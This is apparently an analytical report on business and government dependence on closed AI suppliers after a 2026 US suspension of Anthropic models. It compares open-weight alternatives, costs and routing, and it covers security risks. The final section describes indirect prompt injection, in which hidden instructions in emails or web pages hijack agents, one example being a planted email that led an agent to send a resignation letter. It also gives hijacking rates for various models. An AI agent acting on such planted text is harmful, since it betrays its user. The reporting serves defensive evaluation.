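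Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. The company says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, tested its safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with the administration's hostility to Anthropic than with foreign users. Outsiders can't settle the reason for the order without seeing the letter.

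On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had added a filter to it that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and those requests then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. A company whose software depended on Fable 5 therefore had to test it again.

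The consultancy Forrester said the damage was limited because the models had been available for only three days, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the suspension. The same order a year after launch would have interrupted far more work.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret US networks, was among the users affected. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relies on two anonymous sources. One said that some analysts had been told they would lose the model, and the other said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The New York Times also reported a loss of access. These reports are fairly good evidence that parts of the agency lost Mythos 5, but not that the whole agency lost every version. An official told The Economist's defence editor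 that the loss occurred because the NSA teams that test secret networks by attacking them had been allowed to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing, a company's programme. An order aimed at foreigners therefore took a tool from American intelligence staff.

### What customers switched to

The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different suppliers. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% two weeks later, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. The share of Z.ai's GLM models rose to 6.7%. The post lists their earlier share as zero, but its daily figures imply it was 1% to 2%.

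These figures don't show that the suspension caused the switch. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in the same week, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and would have gained users anyway. Anthropic's weekly traffic also fell by only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion. Many of its customers presumably went back to Opus 4.8, since they had to change little more than the model name. OpenRouter's users can change suppliers unusually easily, so large companies with annual contracts probably switched even less.

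The Information reports that some developers and executives felt burned after building apps on Fable 5 and were becoming more interested in open models. It also reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, was trying GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7. But Coinbase's chief executive presented this as a way to keep AI spending flat, so it is better evidence about prices than about fear of a cut-off.

### How allied governments reacted

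British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). According to The Decoder, the European Commission said such measures must not discriminate and called for Europe to rely less on foreign technology. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

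In early June, the EU negotiated with Anthropic for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to use Mythos 5. Days later, the American order barred foreign nationals from the model. When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic was still discussing with officials when other international partners could use the model. A supplier can therefore keep a promise of access only if its government allows it.

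Other governments looked for different suppliers. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. Switching to OpenAI would protect Japan against a dispute between Washington and Anthropic, but not against a broader American restriction. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners.

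European companies were less alarmed than their politicians. Birchall cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of respondents said that cost and performance outweighed sovereignty in deciding where to run AI. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that most European businesses still put performance first, though more were considering combining local and foreign technology.

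### Retirements, refused customers and the Pentagon dispute

Users most often lose access to a closed model because its supplier retires it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, soon restored it for paying customers after users protested, and removed it again in February 2026. Businesses that use an API usually get more warning. Anthropic's policy, for example, has been to give at least 60 days' notice. That is enough time to change a model name but may be too short for a hospital or bank that has to validate a new model before using it. An organisation with downloaded weights can choose when to change models.

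Suppliers also choose their customers. Gordon notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, including Hong Kong. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned, so a company can now lose access if its ownership changes. In June 2025 Anthropic had also cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf makes coding software, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Any company that builds a product on one lab's model runs a similar risk if a competing lab might buy the company.

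In the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, the customer cut off the supplier. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to give way on terms of use because he was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Hegseth gave the company six months to transfer its services to another provider.

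The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the designation unlawful. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after making the designation, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform national-security tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

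A contractor that used Claude for defence work had no part in this dispute but still had to replace the model. Open weights would have only partly protected it. A government can't switch off a downloaded copy, but it can require a company to stop using the model as a condition of a contract. American officials have also considered restricting Chinese models.

### Three suppliers with most of the market

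Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together served about 88% of US enterprise use of language models through APIs, with Anthropic alone serving 40%. If Anthropic had shut down then, the other suppliers would have had to serve about two thirds more demand to replace it (40 ÷ 60). They might not have had enough spare chips, so a customer without an existing contract with one of them could have waited a long time.

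Menlo's estimate is a year old, and concentration varies between groups of users. On OpenRouter, the same three companies handled only about 29% of traffic in the last week of June 2026. Developers there already compare models and prices, and many use Chinese models. Menlo's estimate better describes large American companies that buy through their usual cloud provider.

All three companies are also subject to the US government. Having three suppliers protects a customer well against one supplier's price rise or bankruptcy, but much less against a government order. In June 2026, the administration restricted the newest models from two of the three companies within about two weeks.

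### Why governments want models they can run

Military and intelligence agencies keep some computers on networks with no internet connection, which an ordinary API cannot reach. They also fear that a supplier will decide which tasks a model helps with, and the appeals court found this fear reasonable. Palantir and Nvidia offer US agencies self-hosted Nemotron models to solve both problems. Nvidia cannot withdraw an agency's copy, and the agency can train away refusals that interfere with its work.

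A supplier can't enforce its terms of use once the customer holds the weights. Anthropic's terms, however one judges them, were a check on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without such terms, the remaining checks are the law, the courts and the agency's own rules. People who trust these more than they trust a private company will see self-hosting as an improvement, while others will see it as the loss of a safeguard.

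For other countries, the main concern is dependence on the United States. Nolan reports that the EU relies on outside suppliers for more than 70% of its cloud computing. On June 3, before the suspension, the Commission proposed a package of laws meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, but only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. Sevenard and Cook (2026) note in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that the Commission conceded in a July 7 plan that most frontier capabilities are developed outside the EU, often with no transparent process for deciding who gets them.

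According to The Decoder, some European experts want massive joint investment in European models, while others think Europe can't catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. In *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, Dada calls for both. She argues that countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential chipmaking equipment and parts, should bargain together for access to frontier models. This could work better than ENISA's agreement, because a country that broke such a deal would risk losing something it needs. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, suggested to Nolan that Europe build smaller models that need less computing, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race.

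South Korea has launched a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. Europe's main hope is the French company Mistral, whose models still trail the best American ones. A closed national model can also give a government control. A ministry could run a private copy of a closed French or Korean model on its own servers, provided its contract let it keep the copy if the company failed or changed its terms. Publishing the weights mainly helps the many smaller public bodies, such as town councils and hospitals, that could never negotiate such a contract.

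The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to use its own systems for national security data and American technology for most commercial work. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, dropped Palantir for the French firm ChapsVision, and Germany's domestic intelligence service has also changed vendors. Both cases involve data-analysis software, which is easier to replace with a local product than a frontier model is.

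### What a downloaded copy does not guarantee

A downloaded model keeps working whatever happens to its developer, and the licence may also be permanent. Apache 2.0, for instance, grants perpetual, irrevocable permission as long as the user keeps to its terms. But the user still needs chips to run the model, and will eventually need a newer model.

Relying on foreign chips creates the same political dependence as relying on a foreign model. Dada puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing at 5% and America's at more than 75%. The United States already controls exports of advanced chips to China and could in principle extend those controls to other countries. An organisation's installed chips would keep running, so it would have years to adjust instead of hours. One that rents machines from an American cloud company would have much less time.

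A developer that publishes its weights may keep its next model closed if its strategy changes. Companies that built on Meta's Llama models still have those models, but they can't get the weights of Muse Spark, which Meta kept closed in April 2026. A model that was six months behind the frontier when its developer stopped publishing will be 18 months behind a year later. Llama's users can switch to another open-weight family, but they would have to repeat their fine-tuning and tests. Most of the strongest alternatives are Chinese, and Alibaba has also withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

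Licence terms can also change between versions, as Moonshot's did between K2 and K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but reports conflict about the conditions on GLM-5.3. A company that wants to use GLM-5.3 commercially should rely on the licence file that comes with the weights rather than on news coverage, and should keep a dated copy of that file.

### Contracts with several suppliers and a tested fallback

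Most companies can protect themselves against a cut-off without running their own model every day. Each arrangement in the table covers different events.

| Fallback | One model withdrawn, as with Fable 5 | A whole supplier lost, as with Anthropic at the Pentagon | All American closed models restricted abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model from the same supplier | Works | Fails | Fails |
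| Second American supplier | Works | Works | Fails |
| Open-weight model at a third-party host | Works | Works, if the customer's government allows the model | Works, if the host is outside the order's reach |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Works | Works, on the same condition | Works for as long as the hardware lasts |

A second American supplier helps less than it seems to, because both can fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 5% chance per year of a long cut-off. If the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.25%. But if 2 of those 5 percentage points come from government orders that would hit both suppliers, the chance is about 2.1%, more than eight times as high. A foreign company might therefore want one fallback that no American order can disable.

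The cost of a cut-off determines how much protection is worth buying. If an 18-day interruption costs a firm $20,000 a day and has a 5% chance each year, the expected loss is $18,000 a year. That would justify some engineers' time and a contract with a second supplier, but not half a million dollars of chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3. A payment system or a hospital's emergency service could lose far more per day, and might reasonably pay for its own machines.

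A cheap option in between is for a company to store its own copy of the weights and pay a host to reserve some capacity. K3's weights fit on one ordinary hard drive. The company doesn't need to buy chips, and no one can withdraw its copy. Without the reservation, it could have to compete for machines with everyone else who lost the same supplier.

A fallback model is of little use until someone has tested it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check which internal tools, customer workflows and automatic routing rules used the suspended models. Some software switches to a supplier's newest model automatically, so a company may depend on a model it never chose. Instructions written for one model can also work badly with another. The motor insurer from the previous section could run its private evaluation on the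 fallback model, send it a small share of real claims letters each month, and measure how long a full switch takes.

The insurer should repeat the test whenever either model changes. If the fallback writes acceptable letters but makes too many mistakes on complex claims, the insurer can plan for staff to handle those claims during a cut-off.

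## Are open-weight models good enough, and are they cheaper?

The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability, but they already do much routine work well enough. Many also cost far less per token, even for users who own no hardware. Self-hosting saves money only if an organisation keeps its chips busy. On harder work, a cheap model's mistakes can make it cost more overall than an expensive one.

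### How large the gap is and where it matters

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. Their scores were 8 points lower on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that the lag is longer for hacking, at six to seven months.

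Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, found a similar gap at the end of April. In its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open-weight models scored 54 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 57 for the best models from Google and Anthropic and 60 for GPT-5.5.

An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) used a later version of the same index to measure how many months before each open-weight model's release a closed model had first reached the same score. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Fable 5, released the same month as GLM-5.2, scored 60. For someone choosing between the two new models in June, the nine-point gap would have mattered more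 than the 3.4-month lag.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, or train on the questions by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the open ones lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. A company's own work is more like a private benchmark, because developers haven't tuned their models to it, so the longer estimate may be the better guide for buyers.

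Amazon's Ergo is a recent example of how much a model's ranking can depend on the test. On Amazon's private FMR-Bench, built from tasks in its own businesses, Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 but lost to the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. But Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on three public coding benchmarks. K3.1 Pro also led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' newer Progress Index on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

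A lag of a few months makes no difference for tasks that closed models could already do reliably a few months ago, such as summarising a meeting or sorting customer emails. It matters more for long tasks, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working through a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9%, according to UC Today, so the open model failed almost twice as often.

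On other tasks, the ranking of models depends on how much the user is willing to pay. ITBench-AA tests how well models find the causes of failures in computer systems. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 47%, but Google's small open-weight Gemma 4 scored 37% at $0.14 per task. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30% and cost $2.23 per task, according to Hugging Face.

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects companies to use open models more and more for repetitive automation. He also suggests that closed labs could pull ahead in some areas by training their models directly on users' feedback, which the developer of a downloaded model never sees.

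### Why the adoption figures disagree

According to Mozilla's 2026 report on open-source AI, open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* explains that the third is a share of tokens. But Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites 20% of tokens from the same report, so the usage figure is less certain than it first appears.

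Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) is based on traffic through Vercel's gateway, which passes requests from apps to many different models. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of the tokens, up from 11% in April, but less than 4% of the spending. The 29% is a share of tokens, though it is sometimes misquoted as a share of requests. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

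Open-weight models are even more popular on OpenRouter, where they account for 69.1% of tokens, according to the investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. He warns that OpenRouter covers only part of the AI economy.

Surveys of large companies show different results. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that the open-weight share of the enterprise market fell from 19% to 11% during 2025, according to Aigazine. McKinsey's 2025 report *Open source technology in the age of AI* found that more than half of respondents' organisations used open-source AI. That figure includes organisations that use open-source software tools rather than models, and those that use closed models for nearly everything.

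| Source | What it counts | Open share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla | Tokens | About a third, or 20% by another account |
| Mozilla | Revenue | 4% |
| Vercel | Tokens through its gateway, June 2026 | 29% |
| Vercel | Spending through its gateway, June 2026 | Under 4% |
| Constellation Research | Vercel's enterprise customers with at least one open-weight model in production, June 2026 | About one in eight |
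| Tunguz | Tokens through OpenRouter | 69.1% |
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprise market, 2025 | 11% |
| McKinsey | Organisations using any open-source AI technology, 2025 | More than half |

Price explains most of the difference between the token and revenue shares. If open-weight models process 29% of the tokens for 4% of the money, a token from a closed model costs about ten times as much on average ((96 ÷ 71) ÷ (4 ÷ 29) ≈ 9.8). People tend to give cheap models the jobs that use the most tokens, so this ratio doesn't measure the difference in cost for the same work.

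A few heavy users can also greatly change the token share. DeepSeek's models processed 22.6% of Vercel's tokens in June, more than three quarters of the open-weight total. In Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* for mid-November, Claude and GPT models hold five of the top six places when models are ranked by how many teams use them instead of by tokens.

The gateway figures exclude models that people run on their own machines. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* argues that the figures therefore miss the smallest and cheapest models, which companies probably use for narrow jobs such as translation on a phone. Self-hosted use also brings the developer no revenue, so open models' 4% share of revenue understates how much people use them.

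Three quarters of the executives in a 2025 Capgemini survey preferred proprietary models, Computer Weekly reports, while more than three quarters of McKinsey's respondents expected to use more open-source AI. These results don't contradict each other, because an executive can prefer proprietary models and still expect to use more open-source AI.

### Revolut, SAP and Stripe

Revolut, a British financial technology company, has the most detailed public case. In April 2026 it made Z.ai's GLM the default coding assistant for about 2,000 engineers, and it runs the model on 56 Nvidia B200 chips in the United States. David Abitbol, who manages Revolut's AI infrastructure, said its bill was a tenth of what it had paid Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely*. Revolut's engineers still have closed models for the hardest problems, although TechRadar's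 *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* gives the impression that the company dropped Claude entirely.

The 90% saving is Revolut's own figure. Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* points out that it may leave out the cost of cloud infrastructure, specialist staff and monitoring, and Abitbol has not said whether the company bought its chips or rents them. Engineers at first waited about 14 seconds for a response to begin, and Revolut needed months of tuning to cut that to 1.7 seconds on the same number of chips. A smaller company might not have people who can do this.

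Abitbol also reported that engineers spent 60% less time writing code and finished tasks in 70% less time. But Revolut had limited Claude to $300 per engineer per month, which ran out before the end of the month, and it set no limit on GLM, according to Xataka's *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex*. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from removing the limit. Revolut could have separated this effect from that of changing models by giving a few hundred engineers unlimited Claude for a month.

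The chief financial officer of the software company SAP forecasts gains of more than €2 billion over two years from replacing some of its most expensive models with cheaper ones. CNA's *SAP swaps costly AI models for cheaper alternatives* does not mention whether the replacements are open, though people sometimes cite the switch as a success for open weights. SAP uses more than 70 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and increasingly picks the cheapest one that does a task to the required standard. It still expects its total AI spending to rise. SAP charges customers per completed task, so it can keep the savings as profit.

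UC Today, citing Mozilla's study, reports that the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73% after moving to open models on vLLM software, and now needs only a third as many chips. Stripe was evidently already running models on its own chips, so part of the saving probably came from more efficient software.

Companies have little reason to publicise a failed switch to open models, so the published cases probably make switching look better than it is. The best evidence of movement back to closed models is the fall in open models' share of enterprise use, as measured by Menlo. In *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for Menlo and found that spending was concentrating on a few closed models, which they attributed partly to a lack of breakthroughs from Western open-weight developers. The survey predates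 Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it is a weak guide to what companies would choose now.

### The price of a finished task

Suppliers advertise a price per token, but the cost of finishing a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, how often it has to try again, and how much the supplier charges for input it has already processed. CAISI found in 2025 that a lower list price did not reduce the total bill.

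Open-weight models are sometimes much cheaper than closed ones. In AISI's July tests of hacking ability, one open-weight model cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for a closed model, a saving of about 60%. Another cost $0.28 against $12.50, a saving of about 98%. Because the savings vary this much, knowing only that a model is open-weight is little help in estimating its price.

The Belgian research institute imec ran the same 64 coding tasks on several models in July 2026 and compared paying per token with buying or renting chips. The last column shows the cost per solved task for each model, calculated from the costs in imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*

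| Model | How the user pays | Cost of 64 tasks | Share solved | Cost per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Per token | $98.00 | 62.5% | $2.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | Per token | $92.00 | 63.3% | $2.27 |
| GLM-5.2 | Rented chips | $71.23 | 63.3% | $1.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | Bought chips, 30% busy | $46.12 | 63.3% | $1.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Per token | $2.13 | 41.9% | $0.08 |
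| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Bought chips, 30% busy | $6.33 | 41.9% | $0.24 |
| Qwen3.6, a small model | Per token | $57.67 | 37.1% | $2.43 |
| Qwen3.6, a small model | Rented chips | $1.62 | 37.1% | $0.07 |

GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks, but its token bill was only 6% lower. The two cheapest options solved about two fifths of the tasks for a few cents each.

When imec paid per token, the small Qwen model cost 27 times as much as the better DeepSeek model because Qwen's supplier offered no discount for cached input, which is text the supplier has already processed. A coding agent resends the same files and instructions with every step, so up to 98% of its input can be cached. DeepSeek charges very little for this text.

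Low prices don't require self-hosting. DeepSeek's own service cost a third as much as running the same model on purchased chips that were busy 30% of the time. On its Bedrock cloud service, Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens for Ergo, 3 cents per million cached input tokens, and $3 per million output tokens, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. Amazon also promises not to store prompts or outputs on Bedrock, according to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo* (2026).

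### How much use makes self-hosting pay

An organisation that self-hosts pays for its chips day and night, whether or not anyone uses them. The monthly volume at which it breaks even is:

V = S ÷ (p − h ÷ (u × C))

V is the volume in millions of tokens, S is the monthly cost of staff, and p is the price an outside supplier charges per million tokens. A server costs h per month and could process C million tokens in that time if it ran constantly. The organisation uses a share u of this capacity, so its hardware cost per million tokens is h ÷ (u × C). If that is higher than p, self-hosting costs more than using the supplier at any volume.

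imec's figures imply a price of about $360,000 for a server with eight B200 chips, or $6,000 a month over five years. They exclude power and maintenance, for which $4,000 a month is a rough allowance, and staff. Two engineers might cost $30,000 a month between them. Lambda, a cloud company that rents out such servers, measured about 7,270 tokens per second with GLM-5.2, counting both input and output, which would be 19 billion tokens in a month of nonstop work.

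Revolut's reported cost of 30 cents per million tokens was about a tenth of comparable commercial prices, so a closed model might cost $3 per million. Hosted Ergo would cost $1.40 per million, assuming no caching and the same mix as in Lambda's test, four input tokens for each output token.

| Share of capacity used | Hardware cost per million tokens | Break-even against a closed model at $3 | Break-even against hosted Ergo at $1.40 |
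| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | $3.49 | Never | Never |
| 30% | $1.74 | 24 billion tokens a month | Never |
| 60% | $0.87 | 14 billion tokens a month | 57 billion tokens a month |

Most organisations are near the top of this table. imec cites average utilisation of 15% to 22% for companies' internal developer tools, and thinks even well-run systems rarely exceed 25% to 35%, because demand disappears at night. At 30% utilisation, the break-even volume is 24 billion tokens a month, which would cost $72,000 from a closed supplier. About 120 employees would spend that much if each used $7,300 of AI a year, but that level of use is in the top tenth, and the median employee uses about $140 a year.

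A company can keep its chips busier by giving agents work overnight, such as fixing reported bugs. It can also rent chips and switch them off when nobody needs them. But each server can handle only so many users at once. In imec's test with eight simultaneous users, GLM-5.2 on eight B200 chips was already three times slower than Claude Code.

The result depends on the workload. Caching lowers the outside supplier's price, but it also lets the organisation's own server handle more tokens. *Featherless launches fixed-fee GLM 5.2 private cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a vendor's estimate that implies a price of only about $1.26 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.8. At that price, a server that is 30% busy would never pay for itself. The same vendor offers GLM-5.2 on a private cloud for a flat $7,500 a month, so a team can get a predictable bill without buying a server.

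Revolut's 30 cents looks very low beside these estimates. Its 56 chips would fill seven such servers, which would cost about $216,000 a month at imec's rental prices. To reach 30 cents per million tokens, Revolut would have to process about 720 billion tokens a month, more than five times what Lambda's test suggests seven servers can handle. The figure could still be right if most of the tokens are cached, but then it should be compared with a closed supplier's price for cached tokens, which is also much lower than its usual price.

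None of these calculations include the cost of securing the machines. They also compare only prices, but a hospital or bank may be willing to pay more to self-host so that its data stays in the building.

### When the dearer model is cheaper

Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, at ten times the cost, The Rundown AI reported. Suppose the costs are per attempt, so that Ergo costs c and Opus costs 10c, and that each failure nobody notices causes a loss of L. The expected cost per task is then:

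Ergo: c + 0.35L

Opus: 10c + 0.15L

The two are equal when 0.20L = 9c, or L = 45c, so Opus is the better buy once an unnoticed failure costs more than 4.5 times as much as one Opus attempt. On a different Amazon test, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task. If it cost the same here, an Opus attempt would cost about $14 and the threshold would be about $63. Tracking down one bad piece of code could easily take $63 of an engineer's time.

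An even cheaper model changes little, because a customer can save at most the price of the expensive one. In imec's test, DeepSeek V4-Flash cost about 3 cents per task and Opus 4.8 about $1.53, but DeepSeek's success rate was 20.6 percentage points lower. Opus therefore cost about $7 more for each additional task it solved ((1.53 − 0.03) ÷ 0.206). Opus is the better choice for a company that loses more than that from each unnoticed mistake, even though it costs 46 times as much as DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 solved as many tasks as Opus for slightly less money, so it was the better choice for these tasks whatever a failure cost.

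If the company can test results automatically, it could give every task to Ergo and send only the 35% that fail to Opus. The average cost per task would be c + 0.35 × 10c = 4.5c, less than half the price of using Opus for everything. If Opus can do every task that Ergo can, the pair would solve 85% of tasks, the same as Opus alone. If the two models fail independently, the pair would solve about 95%. The actual share is probably in between, since some tasks are hard for both.

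Starting with the cheaper model saves money only if checking its work is cheap. The saving is 5.5c, or about $7.75 per task at Ergo's $1.41, and a few minutes of an engineer's time would cost that much. Software often comes with automatic tests that cost almost nothing to run, but legal opinions and claims decisions don't, so a company that would have trusted Opus with them unchecked may save nothing.

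### Routing

Routing means sending different tasks to different models. The simplest routers follow fixed rules, such as sending images to one model and code to another. Others estimate how hard each request is before choosing a model, or try a cheap model first and pass failures to a better one. If a company moves 80% of its work to a model that costs a tenth as much, its bill falls by 72% (1 − 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2), provided the cheaper model does that work equally well.

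Routing is already common among heavy users. In May 2026, most apps with more than a million requests on Vercel's gateway used 11 or more models, according to Host Hunters. ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026) reports that Amazon has added routing to Bedrock. Air Street Press' *How Revolut runs AI at scale* describes Revolut's rule: measure first, then use the smallest model that is good enough. Revolut says this cuts costs by up to eight times with no loss of quality. The model that meets this rule can be closed or open.

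Companies can divide work between open and closed models by difficulty or by sensitivity. Revolut gives most of its coding to an open-weight model and keeps closed models for the exceptions. Kevin Cochrane of Vultr, a cloud company that rents out machines for running open models, predicts that businesses will run only about 20% of their work, the part that uses their most confidential data, on open models they control, and buy the other 80% from frontier suppliers, according to Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?*. Boris Renski, whose company Apelogic sells tools for open-source agents, told Fierce Network that even firms committed to Claude or GPT should run some open models, because a supplier can charge more to a customer who can't leave.

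Changing models mid-task can be expensive. The new model has to read the whole conversation at the full price, which for Ergo is 33 times the cached price. A router therefore works better if it chooses a model at the start of a job and changes only when the first one fails.

A router can also hide a broken model. At Revolut, one of the fallback models stopped working and nobody noticed, because other models in the chain kept answering and the company monitored only the whole system's inputs and outputs.

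## What security risks does an organisation take on when it runs open weights?

An organisation that runs its own open-weight model has to do the security work that a closed supplier does for its customers. The model may also be easier for outsiders to manipulate than a closed one. In an independent test published in December 2026, attackers' hidden instructions diverted Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the best closed model. But some closed models also do badly, and the best-known attack almost never works on several Chinese open-weight models. Self-hosting keeps prompts away from the model's developer, in China or elsewhere, but it doesn't remove any bias or flaw in the weights.

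### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

AI agents read material that strangers wrote, such as emails, web pages and code. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an OpenAI test in which a planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it found the email and sent the letter.

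The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, and needs no access to the model or the network. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm line between them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned in December 2025 that developers may never properly fix the problem, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

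People already plant such text on real websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google scanned billions of pages and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. The security company Forcepoint found one page with complete steps for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

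In September 2025, agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the evaluation's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested.

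A public contest soon afterwards produced more mixed results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful act and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The open-weight models were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks collected against the open-weight Qwen model worked on Opus.

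By July 2026 the best open-weight models had become harder to hijack. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none hijacked it. CAISI then used a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. Hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than hijacking the other open-weight models, but fewer than hijacking the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task. As in its biology tests, CAISI left the closed suppliers' filters on, which may explain part of the closed models' lead.

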